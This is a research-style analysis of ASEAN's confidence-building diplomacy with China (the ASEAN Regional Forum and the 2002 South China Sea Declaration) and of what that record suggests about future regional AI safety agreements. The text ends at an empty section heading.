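# What ASEAN's record of confidence-building with China predicts about regional AI safety agreements

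## ASEAN, confidence-building measures and the kinds of AI commitment in question

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded it on 8 August 1967, and its newest member, Timor-Leste, joined in 2025. ASEAN (2026) puts the region's population at 700 million. China, its northern neighbour, has about twice as many people and claims most of the South China Sea. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam also claim parts of it. Since the early 1990s ASEAN and China have negotiated declarations, codes, hotlines and treaties, many of them meant to keep disputes from turning into fights.

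Governments have begun to discuss AI safety commitments, which are promises by states about how they test AI systems, report on them, use them in their armed forces or limit them, with the aim of preventing serious harm. Southeast Asia and China have made few such promises to each other, so there is little direct evidence on whether they could agree on more, or would honour them. The nearest substitute is the record of thirty years of security diplomacy between the same governments, though it is an imperfect one because software is much harder to monitor than warships.

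### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN had no constitution for its first forty years. Its members then wrote their working habits into the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007), adopted at the anniversary summit in Singapore. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basis of decisions. In practice, a decision does not need every member's active support, but any one government can block it by objecting.

If members cannot reach consensus, the Charter lets their leaders decide at the summit how to take the decision. But the leaders also work by consensus, so the objector usually has to agree to be bypassed. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the summit, where the offending state has a seat, and there is no procedure for suspending or expelling a member.

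ASEAN's rules are more flexible for economic commitments. Under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, a willing group can go ahead and let the others join later, provided that every member first agrees to use the formula. Article 21 limits the formula to carrying out economic commitments, so an AI testing standard inside a trade or digital-economy agreement might qualify, but a promise about military AI would not.

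Non-interference is the other rule that matters here. In Article 2, members promise to stay out of one another's internal affairs, and each has the right to a national existence free from outside interference, subversion and coercion. Verification, meaning any way for others to find out whether a party is keeping a commitment, is hard to reconcile with this rule, because sending an inspector into a foreign naval base or data centre comes close to the interference that members promised to avoid.

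The Chair is the member state that leads ASEAN for a calendar year. It hosts the two annual summits, sets the agenda and represents the group to outsiders. The office rotates in the alphabetical order of the members' English names, though the leaders can depart from it. Myanmar was due to chair in 2026, but in 2023, two years after its army seized power, the leaders gave that year to the Philippines. Singapore follows in 2027. A Chair can push a subject up the agenda but cannot override an objection, and the next Chair may have other priorities. The permanent staff cannot make up for this, because the Secretary-General monitors how members carry out agreements and reports to the summit but cannot compel anyone. All members pay equal shares of the Secretariat's budget, which tends to hold the total down because Laos has to contribute as much as Singapore.

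### China as a dialogue partner

China is one of ASEAN's Dialogue Partners, a formal status for outside powers. Member states take turns as "country coordinator" for each partner, and the coordinator co-chairs meetings with that partner. ASEAN and China date their dialogue relations from 1991 and raised them to a "comprehensive strategic partnership" in 2021. The *Plan of Action to Implement the ASEAN-China Comprehensive Strategic Partnership (2026-2030)* lists their regular channels as a yearly summit, a foreign ministers' meeting, a senior officials' consultation and a joint cooperation committee. The two sides also meet in wider bodies, including the ASEAN Regional Forum, a yearly security meeting of foreign ministers, and the ADMM-Plus, which brings together the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) and China, the United States and other partners.

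An agreement between ASEAN and China thus needs the consent of twelve governments. ASEAN's eleven members are supposed to settle a common position first, but the Charter requires them only to "endeavour" to do so. These rules help whichever side prefers delay. China can block a text by refusing it, or can rely on one friendly member to keep ASEAN from proposing it. It can also deal with each member separately, and often does. In the current plan, the two sides promise to promote confidence-building measures in "current and emerging fields of security", but the clauses on AI cover only policy exchanges, research and training.

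### Confidence-building, with and without inspectors

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as giving notice, keeping in contact or agreeing on a procedure, that lowers the risk of conflict by making states' conduct easier to interpret. It aims to keep one side from mistaking a military exercise for an invasion, and does not change the size of armies. The term "confidence- and security-building measure" means much the same thing.

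The best-known examples come from Cold War Europe, and they began modestly. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They agreed to give 21 days' notice of any military manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. The host state decided whether to invite observers, how many could come and under what conditions. Each state could also decide whether to give notice of troop movements outside manoeuvres. The Act describes the whole arrangement as resting on "a voluntary basis".

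Eleven years later the same states tightened nearly every part of it. Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), the notice period rose to 42 days and the threshold for giving notice fell to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. Each state sent the others a calendar of the coming year's exercises by 15 November. It could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless the exercise was on the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless it had announced the exercise a year before the calendar was due.

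The larger change was that any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to agree within 24 hours, and up to four inspectors could enter its territory within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours surveying the area from the ground or the air. Disputes over whether the doubts were reasonable could not delay the inspection. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and military installations could stay closed. The inspectors' report went to all participants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep in its own territory.

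Asian officials and scholars mostly declined to adopt this model. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is a network of research institutes that advises governments. Its *Asia Pacific Confidence and Security Building Measures* (1995) defined the measures broadly, to include formal and informal steps by one state or many that resolve uncertainties among them, and counted ASEAN itself as one. It reported that the region preferred informal structures and personal relationships and distrusted European solutions, and it judged a region-wide transparency scheme like the CSCE's "neither desirable nor feasible". ASEAN claimed in its concept paper for the Regional Forum that its members had reduced tensions among themselves through consultation and frequent high-level visits, without any explicit confidence-building measures. Some scholars have offered "trust-building" as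 a more indigenous name for the practice, according to the reference entry *Trust-Building Measures* (2015).

CSCAP did not consider informality sufficient. It advised that military measures need clearly defined objectives and common agreement on what counts as compliance. It also warned that non-interference, though a genuine principle, should not be an excuse for escaping commitments. People have long disagreed about whether the looser approach builds trust or only produces meetings, and the Regional Forum became the main example in that debate.

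In *Frozen in Time?*, Collin Koh (2023), a naval analyst in Singapore, sorts confidence-building measures by how hard they are to agree on. Declaratory measures state principles and restrict nobody's operations. Transparency measures give others information through channels such as hotlines, notices and observers. Constraint measures limit what forces may do, and range from rules for ships that meet at sea to demilitarised zones. Southeast Asian states favour declarations because these require little of them, and they resist constraints because verifying compliance means giving up some sovereignty. Koh also notes that the measures are meant to create trust, but the region's lack of trust keeps states from adopting them. Governments broke out of this circle at Stockholm, although it took them eleven years and happened as relations between Washington and Moscow were starting to improve.

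### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, so if a state breaks one, the other parties can demand that it stop and repair any damage. A non-binding agreement is a political promise. A state that breaks it risks its reputation and perhaps retaliation, but the other parties have no legal claim against it.

The division is less clear than this suggests. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise and that a third party has authority to interpret or apply. Law becomes softer when any of these three features is weakened. A binding treaty can be too vague for anyone to prove a breach, or it may have exact terms but no court to interpret or apply them. States often prefer softer forms because they are quicker to negotiate and surrender less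 sovereignty.

The European measures show that a commitment can be strict without being legally binding. The Stockholm measures were only "politically binding", yet they set troop thresholds to the thousand and allowed inspections on demand. A researcher who records only whether a text is a treaty will therefore miss how visible compliance is, which mattered most in Stockholm's case.

### When compliance proves little

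Compliance with an agreement does not prove that the agreement works. In the early 1990s a group of scholars of international law and politics, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed most failures to ambiguous texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and recommended help, consultation and openness over punishment.

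*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues in reply that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to sign those they expect to keep. High compliance may therefore reflect easy commitments, and it doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. The important measure is the "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

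A hypothetical state flies 100 drone patrols a year over a reef that its neighbour also claims. If it promises to fly no more than 120, it can comply without changing anything, so the promise has a depth of zero. If it promises to fly no more than 40 and then flies 55, it breaks the agreement by 15 flights but still flies 45 fewer than before. The depth of this stricter promise is 60 if the state would otherwise have kept flying 100. If a shrinking budget would have cut patrols to 60 anyway, the depth is only 20. In that case the agreement removed five flights and the budget removed the other 40.

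The method's weakness is that nobody observes the 60 directly. Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend before then, and admit that either estimate is crude.

Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper promises need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut larger than about 37 percent. Their opponents, whom they call the managerial school, answer that a high chance of discovery deters cheating by itself because it shrinks the expected gain. Both camps therefore have reason to care who can see a breach, but they disagree about whether detection is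 enough to deter cheating.

The argument applies only where each party would gain by cheating while the others comply. Other agreements just coordinate behavior. Once two navies have agreed on a radio frequency for emergencies, for example, neither gains much by secretly using another. Good compliance with such a rule can be real and useful without enforcement, even though the rule requires little.

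An agreement between ASEAN and China can be judged by whether the parties reach it, meaning they adopt a text, and whether they keep it, meaning they act differently because of it. Keeping an agreement in this sense is a harder standard than not breaking it. For each agreement, the evidence is how long the parties took to agree, what legal form they chose, who can see a breach, and whether they kept it. The time taken and the legal form best indicate how likely the parties are to reach a similar text on AI, and the visibility of a breach best indicates how likely they are to keep one.

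### Six kinds of AI commitment

"AI safety agreement" can mean anything from a paragraph of good intentions to a ceiling on what companies may build, and past diplomacy is unlikely to predict the same result for all of them. Six kinds cover most of what states have discussed:

1. Shared principles, such as a joint declaration that AI should be safe and remain under human control.
2. Contact points and incident notification. Each state names an office that others can reach at any hour, and promises to warn them when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm across borders.
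3. Joint testing and standards, under which states examine AI systems by a common method and share the results.
4. Encounter rules for uncrewed and autonomous craft, which settle how a drone boat or aircraft behaves when it meets a foreign vessel, and how others can recognise it.
5. Limits on military AI, for example a ban on letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon.
6. Limits on developing the most capable models, such as a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train one.

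On Koh's scale the first is declaratory, the next two concern transparency, and the remaining three are constraints.

Most of the list draws on two early works on confidence-building for AI. One is *AI and International Stability* by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in 2021. It focuses mainly on armed forces. Besides general norms, exchanges of information and openness about how militaries test their systems, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modeled on the 1972 accord that regulated encounters between the American and Soviet navies at sea. They also suggested keeping such systems out of certain areas and reserving nuclear launch decisions for humans. Kinds four and five on the list come largely from their paper.

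In 2023 Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues wrote up a workshop that the AI company OpenAI had held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. By then the concern had widened from weapons to general-purpose models held by private companies. The participants proposed crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, published documentation of models, marks that identify AI-made content, joint exercises in attacking a model to find its flaws, and shared test data. These measures add to kinds two and three, and they give companies a role that the older measures reserved for governments.

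Neither work set out to cap what developers may build, an idea that entered the diplomatic discussion later. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for international red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a full scheme in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, and its members would check on one another by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. This is very different from confidence-building in the Helsinki sense, since it asks the leading developers to give up something they badly want and assumes from the start that the parties do not trust one another. It also changes Southeast Asia's role. Few of the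 most capable models come from the region, but it hosts some of the data centres that hold such chips, and inspectors would have to ask its governments for entry.

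## The ASEAN Regional Forum and the argument over process without progress

The ASEAN Regional Forum is the oldest security body that ASEAN and China share, and it requires very little of them. Its participants include the United States, Russia, Japan and India, and their officials meet between the yearly sessions of foreign ministers. In more than thirty years the Forum has produced no treaty. Scholars still argue over it because it is a fairly clean test of what talk can achieve. The Forum cannot reward or punish anyone, so if taking part changed China's conduct, the change must have come from talking and associating with the other participants. A regional AI agreement would probably also start with shared principles and regular meetings.

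### Three stages, one of them softened

The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in Bangkok on 25 July 1994, with eighteen participants. ASEAN then had six members, and China and Russia attended as "consultative partners". Emmers and Tan (2009) write in *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy* that ASEAN started the Forum to keep the United States engaged in the region, accustom China to good international behaviour, and make sure that ASEAN itself still counted in regional security.

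The Forum's first meeting settled little. In its founding statement, the ASEAN Regional Forum (1994) agreed to meet every year and endorsed the principles of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, a 1976 pact in which Southeast Asian states agreed to settle their disputes peacefully. The Forum asked Brunei, the next chair, to sort through the participants' ideas, which ranged from nuclear non-proliferation to exchanges of unclassified military information.

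In the concept paper that followed, ASEAN proposed that the Forum evolve in three stages: confidence-building, then preventive diplomacy (diplomatic action to stop a dispute from arising or turning violent), and finally mechanisms for resolving conflicts. ASEAN warned that participants would probably reject any mechanism they saw as intrusive or autonomous until they trusted one another much more. The Forum would therefore take no votes, have no secretariat in the near future, and move at a pace comfortable to everyone.

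When the ministers met in Brunei on 1 August 1995, they adopted the plan but renamed its last stage. The ASEAN Regional Forum (1995) would now aim at the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", and would keep discussing that as "an eventual goal". Emmers and Tan attribute the change to China's demands. *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015) attributes it to China and other cautious participants, and dismisses the new wording as meaningless.

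The other governments gave up little at the time, since ASEAN had not expected to build any mechanism for resolving conflicts soon. But the episode is an early example of how a determined participant can change a text under consensus. China asked for different wording, and the ministers adopted it without China having to walk out or vote against anything.

### How far the Forum has moved

The ministers placed the Forum in the confidence-building stage but allowed work on preventive diplomacy to begin where the two subjects overlapped. ASEAN's (2005) records of the first ten years list a confidence-building group that usually met twice a year, and separate meetings on search and rescue, peacekeeping, disaster relief and mine clearance. The Forum added meetings on terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

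The measures were voluntary and non-binding. Participants could submit a yearly statement of their defence policy, and the ministers encouraged them to report to the United Nations arms register. Nobody had the job of checking whether a defence statement was accurate or complete, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach, let alone who would notice one.

The participants disagreed about preventive diplomacy. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia wanted practical arrangements such as early-warning systems, fact-finding missions and a chair who could mediate. China, Myanmar and Vietnam wanted to agree on a definition first, and feared that it would open their internal affairs to outsiders. Ding Kuisong, a Chinese specialist, suggested that preventive diplomacy could include exchanges of information, training courses for officials and closer contact between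 scholars and diplomats, which differ little from confidence-building.

The ASEAN Regional Forum (2001) did not adopt a definition of preventive diplomacy until July 2001, when it agreed on a statement of concept and principles in Hanoi. ASEAN's *Preventive Diplomacy*, an official summary, still gives the definition's central phrase, "consensual diplomatic and political action taken by sovereign states". The principles confine the practice to conflicts between states and rule out force. They also require that all Forum participants agree to an action and that every party directly involved in the dispute has asked for it.

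Suppose a Chinese patrol ship sinks a Vietnamese fishing boat near a reef that both countries claim, and Vietnam asks the Forum's chair to send a fact-finding team. The team cannot go unless China also requests it, and even then any other participant could object. The government with the most to fear from an investigation can therefore block it without giving a reason.

Progress after 2001 was slow even by this standard. Emmers and Tan report that by 2009 the chair could gather information, liaise with other organisations and consult a register of eminent experts, but participants still disagreed over whether the chair should mediate. A regional centre for reducing the risk of conflict had been considered but not set up. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) produced a concept paper on "moving towards" preventive diplomacy nineteen years after its first meeting. The paper again made action depend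 on consensus and on an invitation.

The Forum has had more success with subjects on which its participants are not adversaries. It took up disaster relief, counter-terrorism, maritime security and non-proliferation, and later cyber security. Rodolfo Severino, a former ASEAN Secretary-General, regarded this as a natural step for a body that found traditional security difficult. Other bodies have taken over some of its original purposes. *All Dressed Up With Nowhere To Go* (Chong, 2022) describes a Forum that seems to lack direction, while heads of government bring Asian matters to the yearly East Asia Summit and defence ministers handle military confidence-building in the ADMM-Plus.

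The participants have kept their promise to meet, but they have not carried out the plan for the forum to evolve. The plan was not binding, so they broke no obligation by this.

### The critics' case

David Martin Jones and Michael L. R. Smith gave the complaint its usual name in their 2007 *International Security* article, *Making Process, Not Progress*. They argued that admirers of ASEAN had mistaken a growing number of meetings for growing cooperation, and that its rules of consensus and non-interference left stronger states free to do as they liked.

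A strong state can safely join a body like the ASEAN Regional Forum because membership commits it to nothing it has not accepted. It earns a reputation for cooperation by attending and speaking courteously. It withholds consent from any proposal that would restrict it, and a diplomatic culture that avoids confrontation discourages the other members from pressing. Outside the meetings, it can deal with its smaller neighbours one at a time. The hosts have little reason to complain, since their own standing depends on the strong state's attendance.

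The Forum's record fits this account well. It has not taken up the Korean peninsula, Taiwan, the South China Sea or Kashmir as cases for preventing conflict. Ministers have commented on some of them. In 1995 they expressed concern about overlapping claims and urged claimants to reaffirm the principles of international law, but they attached no procedure to the request.

Evelyn Goh, a scholar of Asian security, argues in her Asan Forum essay *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order* that order in Asia depends on a bargain among the great powers, which forums led by ASEAN cannot supply. If she is right, majority voting would not have rescued the ASEAN Regional Forum, because China could have stopped attending after losing a vote on the South China Sea.

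Emmers and Tan agree with the critics that the Forum failed, but they explain the failure differently. They examine the causes usually given (too many members, devotion to sovereignty, great powers with opposed aims) and find that each was also present in groups that did manage some preventive diplomacy. The European Union had as many members as the Forum. The Six Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme brought together governments with sharply different interests. China and the ASEAN states negotiated the 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea despite their concern for sovereignty. So none of these causes can explain the Forum's failure by itself.

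Emmers and Tan argue that rigidity set the Forum apart. ASEAN's habit of quiet consultation had worked because it was informal and governments could adapt it. The Forum turned the habit into official procedure, which participants then defended for its own sake. Emmers and Tan describe a 2007 meeting in Brunei of the same research network, CSCAP, whose advice on confidence-building had shaped the early debate. A speaker listed fact-finding missions, mediation and arbitration already under way in the region and called them preventive diplomacy. A senior CSCAP figure from an ASEAN country took offence at the term.

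They suggest that the Forum may sometimes practise preventive diplomacy without admitting it. Their example is March 1996, when China held military exercises to intimidate Taiwan before its presidential election and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The Forum gave Washington and Beijing a place to talk, and so may have helped to calm the crisis. It can deserve only a little credit, because officials met under its auspices in Jakarta in April and the ministers did not meet until late July, four months after the exercises.

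The comparison with other bodies is also weaker than it first appears. The European Union has courts and binding law. The Six Party Talks stopped in 2009, the year of the paper, and have not resumed. China hosted them and wanted a result. The talks on the South China Sea likewise produced a text because China had decided it could accept one. Informality may have helped, but these cases fit equally well with the explanation that regional diplomacy advances when China sees an advantage in it. The Forum's defenders reply that talk can change what a government sees as its advantage.

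### The defenders' case

Defenders accept most of these facts but question the standard used to judge the Forum. They ask how the meetings affected the participants, and in particular whether China came to think about security differently.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regionalism, argues that Asian institutions work by passing on norms. One of these is cooperative security, the idea that states are safer working with potential rivals than organising against them. Theorists of socialisation, the process by which newcomers adopt a group's norms, commonly distinguish actors who follow the group's rules because membership requires it from actors who have come to believe in them. Acharya places China, Vietnam and India in a category between the two, "Type III internalization", in which states act from both calculation and conviction.

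Alice Ba, in *ASEAN and the Changing Regional Order*, credits the Forum with bringing ideas of cooperative security into the wider region. In her account, the ASEAN states dealt with China by arguing, consulting and looking for positions both sides could accept, without threats or payments. This kind of persuasion works both ways, so ASEAN also had to adjust. On that reading, softening the third stage was a reasonable concession to keep China in the talks while the argument continued.

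Both accounts are hard to test because a polite state and a persuaded state may behave identically. Alastair Iain Johnston made the most careful attempt in *Social States* (2008). He studied Chinese diplomats in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, looking for cooperation that China's material interests could not explain. He distinguished three ways a group can change a newcomer.

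Imagine a diplomat who files a yearly statement of her country's defence policy with the Forum:

- She may file it because every other delegation has done so and she does not yet know the customs. Johnston calls this **mimicking**.
- She may dislike the idea but file anyway, to win approval or avoid embarrassment. This is **social influence**: her behaviour has changed, and her opinion has not.
- The discussions may convince her that openness makes neighbours less fearful and her own country safer. This is **persuasion**, and she should go on favouring openness when nobody is watching.

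Johnston found a Chinese example of each. China entered the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980 with few arms-control specialists, and at first learned by copying other delegations' routines and organisation. Social influence best explained why China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban locked in China's disadvantage. Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to account for the decision, and stressed how much Chinese officials cared about looking responsible.

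The Forum was his example of persuasion. Its weak enforcement helped, because delegates who feel no threat are more willing to listen. The same people kept meeting, and the Forum decided by consensus, so China had no reason to fear being outvoted.

Chinese officials had joined the Forum suspecting that the United States would dominate it or that smaller states would combine against China over the South China Sea. Johnston cites several kinds of evidence that their attitude changed. Delegates who had kept to prepared statements began to take part in informal discussion. China had resisted the confidence-building agenda but came to help run it, and in March 1997 it hosted the confidence-building group in Beijing with the Philippines as co-chair. Its officials and scholars began to use the language of "mutual security", in which a state cannot be safe while its neighbours feel threatened. Inside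 the Foreign Ministry, a small group around the officials who handled the Forum argued for multilateral diplomacy against sceptical colleagues.

Johnston then considered whether the same changes could be explained without Chinese officials having changed their minds. Material pressure was the easiest alternative to dismiss, since the Forum had none to apply. Deception was harder to dismiss, but if China had only been pretending, the new language should have appeared mainly in front of foreigners, whereas Chinese specialists also used it in arguments among themselves. A shift in the balance of power does not fit well either, because the United States and Japan were strengthening their alliance in 1996 and 1997, which should have made Chinese officials more suspicious of a forum that included both.

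Much of this rests on interviews and on interpreting a small circle of officials, so outsiders cannot easily replicate it. The claim is also narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest, because it is not a theory of how whole states become socialised. Foot, who thought the book impressive, stressed in her review that its subject is how institutions affect individuals and groups, and how those people then try to influence policy.

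### Socialisation or convenience

The most useful evidence of whether a government has been persuaded to cooperate or merely finds it convenient is how it acts when cooperation conflicts with its other interests. In the 1990s the Forum asked China to attend meetings, host a few and publish some information about its defence policy. In the terms that Downs and colleagues used for treaties, the depth of cooperation was close to zero. China was also weaker than it is now and keen to reassure its neighbours while its economy grew, so a purely calculating government would have done much the same. Johnston's evidence from private argument is valuable because it does not depend on such a conflict, but it shows only the views of particular officials, not how much those views influenced important decisions.

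China did accept one firmer commitment in 2003, when it joined the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, six years before the United States did. Emmers and Tan read this as a sign of accommodation. The treaty is binding, but keeping it would require China to give something up only if a dispute later grew serious.

The persuaded officials seem to have had very little say over China's ships. The Foreign Ministry sent the delegates to the Forum, but it did not command the navy or the maritime patrol agencies. The International Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflict, reported in *Stirring up the South China Sea* (2012) that the ministry was supposed to coordinate the many Chinese agencies active in those waters but lacked the authority to do it. The ministry's low rank was part of the problem. From 2002 to 2017 no career diplomat sat on the Politburo, the group of about 25 people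 at the top of the Communist Party, while the armed forces held two seats. In 2018 the coast guard came under the Central Military Commission, which moved it even further from the diplomats.

The same gap could open under an AI agreement. Diplomats may sincerely come to believe in testing and warning, but the people who build the models or buy the weapons don't answer to them. A regional meeting that includes only foreign ministries would train people who cannot deliver what they promise.

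China's conduct at sea after 2010, including the building of artificial islands in disputed waters, was the first high-stakes test of the broad version of the socialisation argument, which hoped that what diplomats had learned would spread through the government as China joined more institutions. The conduct counts against that hope. China kept attending the Forum throughout, but whatever restraint had accompanied its participation did not last. This does not refute Johnston's own finding, which concerns certain officials up to 2000. Those officials may have kept their views and lost the argument at home, or power may have shifted to people who had never attended such meetings.

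In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Johnston argued that commentators had exaggerated the change in Chinese diplomacy, and treated the South China Sea as the main exception. That exception is serious here because the South China Sea is where ASEAN's members most needed China to behave differently. The critics predicted that China would stop cooperating when cooperation conflicted with its interests, and at sea it largely did. The defenders can point to the years in which China's diplomats made concessions without being offered rewards or threatened, which is hard to explain if China cooperated only when it was convenient.

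Alden objects to how both sides have framed the question, because studies of how institutions socialise China have largely ignored the institutions that China sets up itself, such as the Boao Forum for Asia and its forum with Latin American and Caribbean states. These are based on norms that Beijing favours, including equality, mutual benefit and non-interference, and some receive Chinese funding. By the 2010s China was learning the rules of some meetings and choosing the rules of others, where officials from smaller states may be the newcomers.

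Recent research has moved away from a single verdict on ASEAN. Southgate (2025) asks why its members have a mixed record in balancing against outside threats. She uses the idea of "institutional balancing", in which states pursue power and influence through multilateral bodies, and examines the conditions that lead members to align with one another. This approach emphasises what happens among the ASEAN states before they face China. The Forum does little to help them align, since it works by consensus and China, as a member, can object to any measure they might want it to adopt.

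## The 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea

The Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea was the first text about the dispute that China signed with ASEAN as a group. It is non-binding and has ten paragraphs, most of them as general as anything the Regional Forum produced. One clause, a promise to leave uninhabited reefs and islets uninhabited, is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the parties have kept it much better than the vaguer promises.

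The dispute concerns two main groups of islands and reefs. China holds the Paracels, in the north, which Vietnam also claims. Brunei, China, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim some or all of the Spratlys, farther south. Taiwan occupies territory in the Spratlys but is not a party to the Declaration.

### Ten years from Manila to Phnom Penh

In 1992 China passed a law claiming the Paracel and Spratly islands, and licensed an American company to look for oil on what Vietnam considers its continental shelf. In Manila that July, ASEAN (1992) urged restraint, proposed a "code of international conduct" based on the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, and invited all parties to subscribe to its declaration. Vietnam, not yet an ASEAN member, supported the declaration. According to the Vietnamese scholar Tran (2011), in *Compromise and Cooperation on the Sea*, China replied that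 the islands did not concern ASEAN and that it would not discuss them multilaterally.

In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which lies in the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines, a founding member of ASEAN. A state controls fishing and minerals in this zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China had used force in the South China Sea in 1974 and 1988, but against Vietnam, which was not yet in ASEAN. In August 1995 China and the Philippines agreed on an eight-point code of conduct. ASEAN's foreign ministers endorsed the idea of a regional code in 1996, and in December 1998 its leaders decided to write one.

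Vietnam and the Philippines were supposed to draft the code together, but they failed because Vietnam insisted on including the Paracels, and each then presented its own version. Malaysia complained that the Philippine draft looked binding, and Indonesia also wanted a non-binding text. Malaysia preferred a code limited to the Spratlys, which would have let it consolidate the posts it already held and avoid a direct dispute with China. ASEAN agreed on a draft in November 1999, on the understanding that the code would be purely political.

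China rejected it the same month. Its own draft treated the Paracels as a matter for China and Vietnam alone, contained no ban on new occupation or construction, and called for an end to military reconnaissance near the disputed areas, a demand aimed at the United States. The two sides began negotiating a common text in March 2000. The Philippines threatened to leave unless China took the principle of "no new occupation" seriously. China offered to let ASEAN choose whether the code would cover the whole sea or only the Spratlys. Tran interprets this as an attempt to divide ASEAN, since Vietnam and Malaysia wanted opposite answers.

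In July 2002 Malaysia's foreign minister, Syed Hamid Albar, proposed a political declaration in place of a code. ASEAN's foreign ministers and China's vice foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed it in Phnom Penh on 4 November, ten years after the Manila statement and two years and eight months after joint drafting began. ASEAN (2002) still called it a "Declaration on the Code of Conduct" in the headline of its news release.

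### Why the binding code was dropped

ASEAN and China had been negotiating a code of conduct but signed a declaration instead. In a commentary published two weeks after the signing by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Ralf Emmers blamed China's refusal to compromise on sovereignty, its habit of offering separate codes to individual claimants, and mistrust among the ASEAN claimants. A March 2026 article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, describes the Declaration as a mutual effort and attributes the change to disagreement over the code's scope and enforceability.

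The order of events supports dividing the blame. ASEAN had given up on a binding text in its own 1999 draft, before China rejected it and almost three years before Malaysia's proposal. In 2002, ASEAN gave up a detailed code that covered a defined area. Tran concludes that a vague declaration was the only way for ASEAN to save face and appear united.

According to Emmers, China obtained three further changes. The parties would work towards a code only "on the basis of consensus". The Declaration would not define the area it covered, mainly because China opposed any mention of the Paracels. The paragraph on self-restraint no longer included the words "erection of structures". Vietnam had wanted a promise not to build new structures, and Emmers suspected that China refused because it planned to build some.

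China also made a concession by accepting restrictions on new occupation, which its own draft had not included. Tran attributes the shift partly to the attacks of September 2001, after which the Philippines, Malaysia and others drew closer to the United States. China wanted to discourage those ties, calm fears of its growing power and expand its trade with Southeast Asia. It signed a framework for a free trade area at the same summit.

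### What the parties promised

ASEAN's *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* contains five main promises:

- **Peaceful settlement.** The states directly concerned will resolve their disputes through "friendly consultations and negotiations", without the threat or use of force.
- **Self-restraint.** The parties will avoid activities that would "complicate or escalate disputes and affect peace and stability".
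- **Uninhabited features.** As one example of self-restraint, they will refrain from inhabiting features that were uninhabited in 2002.
- **Notice of exercises.** They will seek to build trust by, among other steps, notifying one another of joint or combined military exercises, on a voluntary basis.
- **Cooperation.** They "may explore or undertake" joint work on the marine environment, scientific research, safety of navigation, search and rescue, and crime.

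The parties also agreed to work towards a code of conduct, which they are still negotiating. They promised to consult regularly on how they were observing the Declaration, but gave nobody the authority to investigate or rule on complaints. When officials met in December 2004 to discuss carrying it out, China opposed inviting experts from outside the region to the working groups.

Beckman (2025), a specialist in the law of the sea in Singapore, writes in *The Role of ASEAN in Developing a Code of Conduct* that the same officials took seven years to agree on guidelines for the Declaration, from 2004 to July 2011. Negotiating the Declaration's common text had taken less than half as long. The senior officials responsible for the Declaration still meet, and held their 25th session in Cebu in January 2026 (ASEAN, 2026).

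### Notice and cooperation

The Declaration's promise to give notice of military exercises is hard to break because notice is voluntary, no size threshold or deadline applies, and the promise does not seem to cover a navy that trains alone. The Stockholm measures set both a threshold and a deadline. In 2026 more than 17,000 troops took part in Balikatan, the yearly American-Philippine exercise, and the Declaration set no date by which Manila had to tell Beijing about it. In 2025 Beckman was still proposing that coastal states tell their neighbours in advance about live-fire exercises with outside navies, which suggests that the clause had not established a reliable practice.

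The Declaration's list of subjects for cooperation largely repeats the one in the Manila statement of 1992. Beckman reports that cooperation on these subjects, which was expected to be easy, has proved difficult. He attributes this to the lack of a "without prejudice" clause, a standard sentence which provides that a state does not weaken its own claim, or recognise anyone else's, by taking part in a joint activity. If China invited Vietnam to survey fish stocks around a reef that both claim, and Vietnam accepted a Chinese permit, China could later cite this as evidence that Vietnam had accepted Chinese jurisdiction. Vietnam's safest course would be to decline, even if the survey itself were harmless.

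### The promise about uninhabited features

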